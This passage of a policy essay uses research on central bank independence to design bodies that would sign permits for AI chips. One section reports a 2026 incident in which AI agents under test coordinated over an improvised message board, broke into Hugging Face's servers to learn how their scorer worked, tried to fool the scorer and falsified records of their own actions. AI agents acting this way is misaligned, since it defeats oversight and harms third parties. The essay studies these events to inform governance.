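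Even the result for industrial countries came almost entirely from the limits on lending to the government. The provisions on the governor's position, policy conflicts and the bank's objective made no significant contribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a review written for American legislators, also found that one factor, apparently the financing of the government, drove the results, and criticized researchers for tending to neglect this. Strong provisions often appear in the same law, which makes their effects hard to separate, so the finding does not prove that dismissal rules are useless. But these studies do not show that any particular dismissal rule works, either.

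Newer studies follow each country over time. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, used Romelli's index for 134 countries from 1972 to 2023. In that period, 348 reforms raised legal independence and 95 lowered it. On a transformed scale like the one above, inflation averaged about 10 percent before a country's largest reform and about 5 percent afterwards. That comparison overstates the reforms' effect, because inflation fell in much of the world over the same decades. Their model therefore controls for changes common to all countries in a given year and for each country's fixed characteristics. It also controls for inflation in the previous four years and for factors such as public debt, trade and the quality of democracy.

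Inflation is persistent, meaning that a high rate this year tends to raise next year's. A reform that lowers inflation a little at first therefore has a growing effect. If *β* is the first effect and *γ* is the share of inflation that carries over, the long-run effect is

*β / (1 − γ)*

For advanced economies, *β* is −2.39 and *γ* is 0.65, so a move across the whole index, from 0 to 1, has a long-run effect of about −6.8 on the transformed inflation scale. A more realistic reform, from 0.25 to 0.75, has half that effect, which converts to a long-run fall in annual inflation of about 3.7 percentage points. The same reform lowers inflation by about 10.2 points in developing countries. In advanced economies, about a third of the effect is immediate, and nearly all of it occurs within ten years.

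This is the opposite of the 1992 finding that the law mattered only in industrial countries. Athanasopoulos and his coauthors suggest that timing may explain part of the change. Developing countries passed most of their reforms after 2010, and people who had little trust in the central bank to begin with needed years to believe that a new law meant anything.

*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, 2025) found a similar delay in the effect of reforms on money supply growth relative to the economy. In data from 155 countries, larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect. The effect was strongest in democracies, and stronger in countries that had not reversed earlier reforms.

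### Other explanations for low inflation

Adam Posen argued in the mid-1990s that a country that hates inflation may give its central bank independence and also do everything else that keeps prices stable. Campillo and Miron's *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997) tested independence against other possible causes and found that it mattered little, while openness to trade and the government's need for revenue mattered more.

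Following each country over time answers part of this objection, since a lasting national dislike of inflation is the same before and after a reform. It does not help if attitudes change just before the reform, as when a public tired of inflation elects a government that rewrites the central bank law and cuts the deficit in the same year. Athanasopoulos and colleagues tried to address this by using only the part of a country's legal independence that they could predict from its own past score, its neighbors' laws and any recent program with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They got similar results. However, the IMF usually asks for tighter budgets along with legal reforms, and tighter budgets can lower inflation by themselves, so this test does not fully separate the two effects.

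Causation also seems to run in both directions. Cukierman and colleagues compared one decade with the next and found that high turnover of governors predicted higher inflation later, and that high inflation predicted higher turnover. They called this a vicious circle, in which a central bank that fails to control prices loses public respect, making it easier for the government to interfere.

Nagel, who is president of the Bundesbank and so has an interest in the answer, concludes that most studies that address these problems still find an effect, though often a smaller one. The studies he lists disagree about where it occurs. One from 2019 found it only in developing economies, and one from 2021 only in advanced ones. Another let the effect vary across more than 100 countries and found it significant in only a minority. The averages of 3.7 and 10.2 points are therefore poor predictions of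 the effect in any single country.

Part of the variation probably comes from the strength of the surrounding institutions. Acemoglu and coauthors argued in 2008 that central bank reform does little where leaders are unconstrained enough to undermine it, or where they are already so constrained that policy was never very bad. The largest gains should come between these extremes. They also described a "seesaw effect", which Jung and colleagues explain as a government trying to regain through political appointments the control it gave up by law.

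The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, recommends in *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* that researchers stop trying to measure independence. Its main example is Japan, whose central bank had one of the weakest laws in the world until the 1990s and still kept prices stable. Japan scored 0.18 in the 1992 index of legal independence, yet its inflation in the 1980s was 3 percent, the same as West Germany's. The usual explanation is that Japan's finance ministry, which had great influence over the bank, also disliked inflation. Mercatus replies that such explanations depend on political culture, which no legal index measures. It would prefer that governments work on making central banks transparent and accountable.

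Japan shows that a country can have stable prices without legal independence, but not that the law has no effect elsewhere. The newer studies compare Japan only with itself at other times, so a lasting peculiarity of its politics should not distort their results. Mercatus argues more persuasively that the Federal Reserve's high scores for legal independence overstate its freedom in practice, which hardly anyone had data on until recently.

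### Counting the pressure itself

*Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder 2021) draws on country reports by two commercial research firms, which cover monetary policy regularly and in a similar way everywhere. For each of 118 central banks in each quarter since 2010, Binder recorded whether a report mentioned political pressure and whether the bank seemed to resist or give in. About 10 percent of the banks faced reported pressure in an average year between 2010 and 2018, and in over 90 percent of the cases, politicians wanted easier money.

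Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, extended the data into 2019. By then, 39 percent of the banks had come under pressure at least once. On average, 6 percent were under pressure in a given quarter, and the share reached 14 percent in early 2019. The true figures are probably higher, since a minister's private phone call would not appear in a commercial report.

Across the whole sample, legal independence had almost no relation to how often a central bank came under pressure, although in poorer countries stronger laws went with slightly less pressure. Turkey's central bank was near the 90th percentile for legal independence but faced pressure in 60 percent of the quarters studied. Political conditions predicted pressure much better. Pressure was less common in democracies and in countries with strong checks and balances, and the best predictor of pressure was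 a nationalist president or ruling party.

Binder also found that pressure explained inflation better than legal independence did. Inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure, even when the bank had reportedly resisted. She suggests that people began to doubt the bank and expected higher inflation, which then pushed up prices. That would fit Barro and Gordon's model, but her data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that politicians pressure central banks when the economy is already heading for trouble.

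Thomas Drechsel of the University of Maryland studied one country over a much longer period, using records of meetings between American presidents and the heads of the Federal Reserve from 1933 to 2016. Because not every meeting involves pressure, he identified it in the data using Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign to influence Arthur Burns. Central Banking's *Past US presidents' Fed pressure raised inflation* reports his finding that political pressure tends to raise inflation more than an ordinary cut in interest rates does. His column for ProMarket adds that pressure raises expected inflation strongly and for a long time, but does little for economic activity. These results roughly match the theory's prediction that a president who gets his way will see higher prices but no lasting boom.

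His method relies heavily on Nixon, and one president's dealings with one chairman may be a poor guide to the rest. Still, the law protecting the Federal Reserve changed little after 1935, so differences in how hard presidents pushed were mostly differences in practice, which a legal index misses. Eijffinger and de Haan review the research on political pressure and conclude that it often makes central banks change their policies, and that populist governments are not the only ones to apply it.

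### What this can say about key holders

Nobody could repeat these studies for chip permits. Athanasopoulos and his coauthors had 5,141 yearly observations, each with an inflation rate that both supporters and critics of the central bank could look up. Three key holders would supply 30 observations in a decade, with no comparable measure of results. A drafter can copy provisions from central bank law, but the estimates of what those provisions achieve, including the 3.7 percentage points, would not apply to key holders. The applications below are inferences from the central bank evidence, because no source tests them on key holders.

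Central banks also had more time than a key holder might get. Their reforms took about ten years to work fully, as people watched the inflation figures and gradually came to trust the new arrangement. In the scenario behind Buterin's permit, human-level AI was perhaps three years away. Setting up the key holders early would give them time to recruit staff and establish routines, though years without a crisis would not show whether they would stand firm in one.

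Limits on lending to the government have the best record of any provision in the 1992 study. Long terms and dismissal rules protect a governor who refuses a government's request, but a lending ban removes the governor's power to agree, so a finance minister has less to gain from pressuring them. The nearest equivalent for a key holder is the narrower delegation in which members only certify whether a listed event has happened. It would be weaker than a lending ban because a dangerous AI event is harder to recognize than a loan, and pressure would shift to the judgment of whether one had happened.

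Binder's figures give a rough idea of how often to expect pressure on key holders. If each of three holders had an independent 10 percent chance of coming under pressure in a given year, at least one would face it in about 27 percent of years. This is probably too low, since far more would depend on a key holder's decision than on a quarter-point change in interest rates.

Nearly all the pressure that Binder recorded was for easier money, which corresponds to pressure on key holders to keep signing. The three-signature rule helps against such pressure, and placing the holders under different governments would make all three less likely to give in at once. The central bank data provide almost no evidence about pressure to withhold a signature.

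Her finding about banks that resisted also matters for deterrence. In the earlier developer example, news that ministers were pressuring the members could lower the developer's estimate of the chance of a pause below the one third needed to deter the project, even if every member intended to resist.

The best-supported lesson from central banks is that strong legal protection can exist alongside heavy political control. Argentina's law allowed the central bank's governor to be removed only for cause, yet the bank had a new governor almost every year. The problem would be worse for a key holder. When a central bank gives in to political pressure, prices rise and the public notices within a year or two. If a key holder gave in, its signing record would still look normal in quiet times.

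Outsiders would therefore have to judge the body's independence by other signs, starting long before any emergency. They could count the members who left before their terms ended, as Cukierman and his coauthors did with governors, and the members' meetings with officials and company executives, as Drechsel did with presidents. A charter could require the body to keep these records. A sudden rise in either number would be worrying. Low numbers would be harder to interpret, because members who had already agreed to whatever the government wanted would also keep their jobs and need few visits.

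## Writing the mandate

The mandate is the part of a charter that states what officials must try to achieve. For a key holder, it must specify the conditions under which members may withhold the weekly signature and who decides whether those conditions are met. Central banks have had written goals for decades, and the wording of those goals varies more than their similar inflation targets suggest.

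### Four ways to write a central bank's goal

| Central bank | Goal in law | Who chooses the number |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1989 act | Stable prices | The finance minister and the governor, in a public agreement |
| Bank of England, 1998 act | Stable prices and, subject to that, the government's policy on growth and employment | The Treasury, at least once a year |
| ECB, EU treaty | Stable prices and, subject to that, the EU's general economic policies | The ECB |
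| Federal Reserve, 1977 amendment | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, unranked | The Federal Reserve |

New Zealand's first agreement, in March 1990, set a target of 0 to 2 percent inflation by the end of 1992. Later agreements widened the range to 0 to 3 percent in 1996 and moved it to 1 to 3 percent in 2002. A government could choose a higher inflation target, but its finance minister had to sign a public document to do so.

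The Federal Reserve has the most room to choose. It set its own 2 percent inflation target in 2012, and when inflation and unemployment are both high, its members decide which to fight first. The ECB also sets its own inflation target, but the treaty ranks its goals.

A numerical target makes failure plain to the public. British inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022 against a target of 2 percent, and nobody could dispute that the target had been missed. Andrew Bailey's *Report to the Treasury Committee* (2026) covers a milder case, in which Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had to account to members of Parliament for 15 months in which headline inflation had risen. He pointed to the lingering effects of earlier shocks. The members could reject that explanation, but they and Bailey were discussing the same inflation figure.

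A numerical target also protects the officials, because a minister who demands lower interest rates while inflation is above target is openly asking the bank to miss a goal that the government set.

### Financial stability as the closer comparison

Most central banks set interest rates and also try to prevent financial crises, and the second job is much more like a key holder's work. Bailey compared the two jobs in *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking*, a speech at Columbia University in April 2026. He said economists have paid little attention to how independence works for financial stability, and he described the delegation of power in that area as "a less robust contract".

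Part of the trouble, as Tucker also noticed, is that financial stability has no measurable target. It is the absence of instability across many parts of the economy at once, and it is hard to say where acceptable risk ends and potential instability begins. Success, in Bailey's words, comes "when nothing happens". Similarly, if a key holder signed permits for a year without incident, nobody could tell whether AI had been safe or the world had been lucky.

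The other difference is lobbying. Interest rates affect everybody, but a rule on bank capital costs particular banks money, and ministers may have to choose between those banks and the central bank. Bailey finds the pressure strongest where a regulator deals with individual firms. It also grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when regulators should be building up defenses. After he quoted the economist Hyman Minsky on how people come to believe that a new era has begun, someone asked him whether Minsky's ideas were out of date.

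Buterin's universal signature would spare the members some of this pressure, because no company could ask for an exemption of its own. But a mandate that relied on measurements inside individual companies would bring it back, since each company would have a reason to contest its result.

The members should also expect opposite complaints at the same time. In a later speech, *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), Bailey said that some critics think central banks are too close to the financial industry, while the industry thinks they regulate it too much. He conceded that criticism from both sides does not prove the central banks right. He argued that their authority comes from elected representatives, who define their objectives and can change them.

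Bailey's proposed remedy is to give both jobs a single goal, protecting the value of money. Price stability protects what a pound will buy, and financial stability would protect its face value, so that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in another. He left open whether this covers enough, since much lending now happens outside banks.

Face value is easier to check than "stability", because depositors either can or cannot get their money out in full. A mandate for chip permits might benefit from a similarly clear test, such as whether a developer can find and stop every running copy of its own systems. This test would not measure how likely a catastrophe is, and a company could pass it with a system that had already done harm. But inspectors could run it in drills long before an emergency.

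### Keeping the mandate narrow

Central banks took on a much wider role after the 2008 financial crisis. The Bank of England became responsible for supervising banks, and the ECB began to supervise the largest banks in the euro area. Both bought enormous amounts of government bonds. In 2021 the British government added the transition to net-zero emissions to the economic policy that the Bank of England must support. People call this widening "mandate creep", although elected governments asked for much of it.

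It drew criticism from both supporters and opponents of independence. Tucker wants technocrats to give up some of their powers. In her May 2026 speech *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's executive board worried more about outside pressure, especially high government debt and looser financial regulation. But she also said that independence depends on central banks staying within their mandates.

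The political damage is easy to see in Britain. Mani Basharzad argues in *An independent Bank of England isn't working* that independence has become "a licence for technocracy". He describes how Reform's deputy leader accused the bank of costing taxpayers a fortune, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, replied that it had saved the government £125 billion. Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, has questioned the bank's independence and suggested that he might replace Bailey. Whoever is right about the money, a governor who debates a party politician about the public finances has lost some of the distance from politics that independence was meant to give him.

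Key holders would face a stronger version of the same temptation, because they would have one enormous power and, in most weeks, no reason to use it. Campaigners would ask them to withhold the signature until AI companies used less electricity or protected jobs, and some members would sympathize. The charter should therefore forbid them to attach conditions to a signature, and should list the only dangers that can justify withholding it.

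A closed list of dangers will go out of date, which was Buterin's complaint about legislation. Restating the list every year, as Britain does with its inflation target, would help, but it would also give governments a yearly chance to weaken the list just as a dangerous system came close to triggering it. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new rules take effect only after two years, and that delay could apply to removals alone, so that governments could add a danger immediately but would have to wait two years to remove one.

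### Three draft mandates

No one seems to have published a draft mandate for a key holder. The three drafts below are illustrations that assume each key holder has seven members.

- **Measurement:** The members sign every week unless an AI system has run its own code, without permission, on 25 or more servers outside its developer's control.
- **Finding:** The members sign every week unless at least five of them find, on published evidence, that a developer cannot stop an AI system able to cause mass casualties.
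- **Declaration:** The members sign every week unless the participating governments have jointly declared an AI emergency.

Under the measurement mandate, the members have almost no discretion. The discretion belongs to the people who write the list and to whoever does the measuring, usually the company at present. Even an honest company may measure just under the threshold. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company was less sure in the private version of the report, and that the evaluator METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If such an estimate had an error of only 5 percent, there would be nearly a two in five chance that the true figure was above 2.

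METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic can also change its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to those for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for both changes. But if crossing a threshold stopped most of the world's AI chips, every company would press for generous definitions, and most of the political pressure would come while governments were writing or revising the list.

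The finding mandate gives the discretion to the members, and especially to whoever casts the fifth vote. Requiring five votes instead of four matters much more because the members vote often. Suppose each member had a 10 percent chance every week of wrongly concluding that the danger exists, independently of the others. With three key holders, a four-vote majority would cause a needless pause in about 35 percent of years, and requiring five votes would reduce that to about 3 percent. Requiring five votes also increases the risk of missing a real danger. If each member had a 70 percent chance of recognizing one, a given key holder would act on it 87 percent of the time with four votes and 65 percent with five. Members who see the same evidence would make the same mistakes, so the real differences would be smaller.

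The five-vote rule also determines how many people a lobbyist must win over. Even if all 21 members saw a danger, a lobbyist could block the finding by winning over three members of each key holder, nine people in total. Stopping the chips without good reason would take five members of a single key holder. Companies could more easily block a finding by keeping the evidence unpublished, because the mandate as drafted would prevent the members from acting on it.

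Under the declaration mandate, governments decide and the members carry out the decision. This mandate has the clearest democratic authority, and it would stop a key holder from shutting down the chips on its own initiative. But it brings back the commitment problem that justified delegation, because the ministers who are tempted to put off a pause would have to declare the emergency. A government whose companies led in AI could block a pause by withholding its agreement. Pressure would fall on cabinets and heads of government, and the members' independence would matter only if one government tried to bully them into stopping the chips without a declaration.

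Governments might compromise by giving each of the three key holders a different mandate. Because one missing signature stops the chips, the mandate that was easiest to trigger would override the other two.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July 2026 break-in began when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards disabled. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the break-in for METR and the research group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had unsolvable tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked.

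According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on July 11. They went from one compromised server process to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours, and the intrusion lasted until July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

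Suppose the members had signed the permits on Mondays. No key holder existed, so the answers below are inferences.

| Signing day | What the members could have known | Measurement | Finding | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 13 | Nothing | Sign | Sign | Sign |
| July 20 | Hugging Face had reported an intrusion, which OpenAI was only now tracing to its agents | Sign | Sign | Sign |
| July 27 | OpenAI had disclosed its role and stopped the model | Refuse, if they had a server count | Sign | Sign |
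| August 31 | OpenAI and METR had published their reports | Refuse | Probably sign | Sign |

None of the mandates would have interrupted the attack. Agents can carry out such an attack in an afternoon, and the members would learn about it weeks later. Even a refusal to sign takes effect only when the current permit expires. Weekly signing works for dangers that build up slowly or continue after people discover them.

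The measurement mandate gives a different answer because OpenAI counted 41 affected "server workers", more than the 25 in the draft. With a limit of 50, the members would have signed. OpenAI's lawyers could also have argued that a worker is a process and several may run on one machine, so fewer than 25 servers were involved. The draft would also never allow the chips to restart, because the attack will always have happened. Most of the world's AI compute would have stopped indefinitely over an attack that had ended weeks before.

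Under the finding mandate, members would decide whether a developer has lost control of a dangerous system. That is a better question, but they would have struggled to answer it. OpenAI's staff reported that every workload from the model's family had been shut down by July 23. On July 29 they found another version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down too. Members who accepted the company's assurance on July 27 would have been wrong, though probably without serious consequences.

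By August 31 they would have had much more to read, some of it alarming. The agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. But the investigators had agreed with OpenAI to leave out whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances and whether the company's safeguards worked. A majority of five probably would not have formed without answers to those questions.

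Under the declaration mandate, governments would have had six days between OpenAI's disclosure and the signing on July 27 to agree to declare a joint emergency. The attack was over and the model had been switched off, so they would very likely have failed to agree or seen no need.

Signing looks like the right decision on the evidence available in July and August, so the measurement mandate did worst. Measurements may still help force a decision. If crossing a listed threshold required the members to investigate and vote publicly on the finding within a week, a company could not avoid scrutiny by staying quiet, and a disputed server count would not by itself stop the chips.

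### Who supplies the evidence

If a mandate depends on events inside AI companies, the key holders need a way to learn about those events, and asking the companies to report them is not enough. OpenAI had several early signs of a loss of control. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using an internal software repository as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the repository. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand what the communication between agents meant. A legal duty to report a loss of control would not have led to a report, because the company did not know it had lost control.

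The members would therefore need their own inspectors. The nearest existing arrangement is at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's, and compared the evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The company invited them because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

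The comparison between AI evaluators and bank examiners is accurate about where the evaluators work but less accurate about their power. Bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and the bank cannot make them leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke and because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. That seems too harsh, given that METR publicly disputed Anthropic's reading of its own threshold. But Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and a key holder could not rely on access granted by invitation.

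METR's publications also show how access and openness can conflict. Under older terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing. METR saw far more under the new terms, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This is probably to be expected, because an evaluator with deeper access learns more that a company wants to keep from its rivals.

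The finding mandate's requirement of "published evidence" would therefore fail in the cases that matter most. A workable version would let members rely on confidential evidence as long as they published their conclusion and described what they had left out. This would be closer to the "trust us" regime that Tucker dislikes in bank supervision. To reduce the reliance on trust, all three key holders should see the same confidential file, so that each could check whether the others' conclusions followed from it.

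Inspectors without legal powers may also soften what they write. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had also set the dates they could examine, and they could not run the main model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader proposal that METR made shortly before the investigation began. Companies would log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's investigation.

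For key holders, national laws would have to make this access compulsory and punish any company that refused it. The members should not use the signature to enforce access, because stopping everyone's chips when one company withheld its files would punish thousands of organizations that had done nothing wrong. The charter ought to forbid that kind of condition on signing.

Even with full access, the members would need a lot of computing to understand the material. The METR investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and analyzed them using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They found the models often unreliable and hard to check. During a pause, the chips that run the models would be off, so the members would lose this help unless they had some computers outside the permit system.

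## Choosing members, terms and funding

Under the finding mandate, seven people at each key holder would decide whether the chips keep running. A government that cannot change the mandate would still care who those seven are. Central bank laws are designed to limit what share of a committee any one government can choose, and how quickly.

### Who nominates and who confirms

The president nominates the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the Senate confirms them, so a president whose party lacks a Senate majority has to pick someone the other side can accept. The Federal Reserve Act also allows at most one governor from each of the 12 Federal Reserve districts and reserves a seat for someone with experience of small banks, but it has no rule about party membership.

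Senate confirmation is a weak check when the president's party has a majority. *Federal Reserve Board*, a membership history written for Congress (Leubsdorf, 2025), records that the Senate confirmed Lisa Cook by 51 votes to 50 on May 10, 2022, and Philip Jefferson by 91 to 7 the next day. Both became governors on May 23, each with one vote on interest rates.

The ECB spreads the choice of members more widely. The leaders of the euro countries appoint its six-member Executive Board by a weighted majority. These six set interest rates together with the national central bank governors, and each country picks only its own governor.

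The ECB seems the better model for a key holder. Because a finding needs five of seven votes, three members can block it. If no government appointed more than two members of any key holder, no government's appointees could block or force a finding on their own. Two allied governments with four appointees between them could still block a finding, so the cap would work best if the appointing countries had different interests in AI.

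### Length and staggering

A long term lets members outlast the government that chose them, and staggered terms keep one government from choosing many members at once. Congress lengthened Federal Reserve governors' terms from ten years to twelve in 1933 and to fourteen in 1935, according to the statute's history on GovInfo. One governor's term now ends on January 31 of every even-numbered year.

If *n* members serve terms of *T* years and the terms end at even intervals, a seat opens every *T/n* years. When *n* is odd, a majority is (*n* + 1)/2 seats, so a single appointer who relies on expiries needs at most this many years to fill a majority:

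*T(n + 1) / 2n*

The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, one of which expires every two years. American presidents take office in January of an odd-numbered year, and seats open about one, three, five and seven years later. A president therefore fills two of these seats in a first term and reaches a majority of four only in the last year of a second.

A single appointer could fill a majority of seven seats in 4.6 years if terms last eight years, or in 2.9 years if they last five. Five years is the most common term for the head of a central bank, according to an article from Michigan State University, although 41 countries had terms of six years or more at the end of 2023. Iceland, Ghana and Romania all shortened their governors' terms in the early 2000s as part of wider restrictions on their central banks' independence.

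A fourteen-year term is probably too long for a key holder. A member who took office in late 2012 would only now be leaving, and the governments of 2012 could hardly have known what expertise the job would need. The ECB's eight-year term looks more suitable, as long as several governments share the appointments.

A new body also has to stagger its members' first terms, because they all start together. The ECB's first Executive Board, in 1998, began with terms of four to eight years. A key holder could assign the lengths of these terms by lot, so that governments could not give the longest ones to their favorites.

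### How early departures break the calendar

Few governors stay for 14 years. Leubsdorf calculated that those who had left the board since 1936 had served 6.9 years on average, with a median of 5.3. If seven seats each change hands every 6.9 years, about one opens every year, so a president can fill about four in a single term. Jimmy Carter made six appointments in four years, when scheduled term expirations alone would have given him two. Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush each made eight in eight years.

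Events in 2025 and 2026 show how much one seat can matter. When Adriana Kugler resigned from the Federal Reserve Board in August 2025, President Trump had two appointees on it, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, both from his first term. He nominated Stephen Miran to Kugler's seat on September 2, and the Federal Reserve's *Stephen I. Miran sworn in as a member of the Board* (2025) shows that Miran took office two weeks later, which gave Trump a third appointee.

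On August 25 Trump had also announced that he was dismissing Cook, a Biden appointee. If she had left and the Senate had confirmed a replacement, Trump's appointees would have held four of the seven seats in his first year back in office. Without a dismissal or resignation, he would have had to wait for the term that ends in January 2028. The courts have so far blocked the dismissal.

Trump could also have gained a majority if Jerome Powell had left the board when his term as chair ended in May 2026, as former chairs usually do. Powell stayed on as a governor, and Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next* reports that he would remain at least until an investigation into his handling of the bank's building project was over. With no other vacancy, the new chair, Kevin Warsh, needed Miran's seat, as Quartz (2026) explained, so Trump's total remained at three. The Congressional Research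 Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026), an update of Leubsdorf's history, lists the resulting board.

| Term ends January 31 | Governor | Appointed as governor by |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Jerome Powell | Obama |
| 2030 | Christopher Waller | Trump |
| 2032 | Michael Barr | Biden |
| 2034 | Michelle Bowman | Trump |
| 2036 | Philip Jefferson | Biden |
| 2038 | Lisa Cook | Biden |
| 2040 | Kevin Warsh | Trump |

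Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 elections. In *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, Irwin (2026) expects them to block any replacement they consider too close to the administration, and says Powell, Barr and Jefferson may now feel freer to leave early. Before that, the majority had depended for more than a year on a court case and one man's decision not to retire. The drafters of 1935 had planned for neither.

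### Renewal and empty seats

Members who want another term have a reason to please whoever can grant it, so the ECB allows its Executive Board members only one. A US Federal Reserve governor who has served a full 14-year term cannot be reappointed, but one who fills the rest of someone else's term can still be reappointed to a full one, as Powell, Bowman and Cook were. The chair's four-year term is also renewable.

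The ECB closes this gap by giving every replacement a fresh eight-year term, but this gradually disrupts the staggering of terms. Three of its six Executive Board members have terms that end between May and December 2027. A key holder could keep both protections by having replacements serve only the time left and barring them from reappointment, but good candidates may not want a job that lasts 18 months.

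Empty seats would cause more trouble for a key holder than for a central bank. If a finding requires five votes, an empty seat has the same effect as a vote to keep signing. A government that wanted permits to continue could prevent a finding by delaying three appointments in each key holder, even if none of the members were loyal to it. But if a key holder lost its quorum, the chips would stop.

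To avoid vacancies, American law lets governors stay after their terms end until a successor takes office. Miran's term expired in January 2026, and he served until May. A key holder needs a similar rule, but members who stay past their term can lose the seat whenever the government names a successor, and the government can keep a compliant member by naming nobody. A limit of perhaps six months, after which an alternate named in advance takes the seat, would reduce both problems.

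### Committee size

A larger committee makes each appointment matter less. Four loyal governors would be a majority of the Federal Reserve's seven-member board, but they could not set American interest rates alone, because five regional Reserve Bank presidents also vote. A majority of the board still has influence over those presidents, since the board approves their appointments. In December 2025 the governors voted unanimously to reappoint Reserve Bank presidents, which *The Fed just 'Trump-proofed' itself with a unanimous move* (Ma, 2025) described as preempting a shake-up.

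Some critics of the Fed would rely on spreading out the power to appoint officials instead of on long terms. In *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, Katz and Miran (2024) proposed shortening Fed governors' terms and letting the president dismiss them. In return, all 12 Reserve Bank presidents would vote at every meeting, and state governors would choose the directors who appoint those bank presidents. Miran wrote this a year and a half before he joined the board. He and Katz complain that Fed officials may have to resign over their personal trading but face no penalty for ruinous policy. They also argue that the present protections are weak, because a president might dismiss the whole board and win in the Supreme Court.

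The second argument is strong, and it supports having several governments appoint each key holder's members. Letting governments dismiss members at will would work badly for a key holder. A central bank makes decisions regularly, so a government can judge a governor over several years. But a key holder might face only one decision that mattered, and a government that disliked the likely answer could dismiss the members that same week.

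Requiring eight votes from eleven members for a finding would be somewhat safer than requiring five from seven, because a lobbyist would have to win over four people in each key holder, instead of three, to block a finding. However, more people would see the companies' confidential files, and extortionists would have more members to choose from.

### Jobs before and after

Federal Reserve governors work full time and may not own bank shares. For two years after leaving, they may not work for a bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System, unless they served the full term they were appointed to. The exemption is meant to encourage governors to stay, but their median service is 5.3 years, so it does not seem to be enough, perhaps because many other financial firms are free to hire them.

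The act does not stop governors from keeping ties to the White House. According to the Miami Herald, Miran was on leave as chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers when he joined the board, and resigned that post only in February 2026. He voted for a rate cut six times, and when his colleagues cut rates in 2025, he wanted larger cuts. He may well have believed in every vote, and said he did, but a member who can return to a government job will have trouble convincing others of that. Katz and Miran had recommended a ban on moving between the executive branch and the Fed.

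For key holders, a ban on later jobs should cover AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and the governments that appoint members. Continuing to pay members their salary during the ban would make it fairer and easier to enforce. A strict ban on earlier jobs in the industry would be a mistake, because many people who understand advanced AI systems have worked for the companies that build them. They would have to sell their shares before taking office. Members should also be barred from betting against AI shares, since a member who had bet on Nvidia's price falling could profit by refusing to sign.

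### What political appointments change

Governments do choose friendly governors, with measurable effects. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. All three read news reports on each change that was not plainly routine and judged whether the motive was political. They classified 50 changes, or 38 percent, as political. In advanced economies, only 5 of 39 changes were political.

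Professional forecasters expected the political appointees to be softer on inflation. When expected inflation rose by 1 percentage point, forecasters raised their interest rate forecasts by 0.73 points under an ordinary governor but by only 0.49 points under a political appointee. Surprises in the inflation figures also moved expectations for the coming year about twice as much under political appointees.

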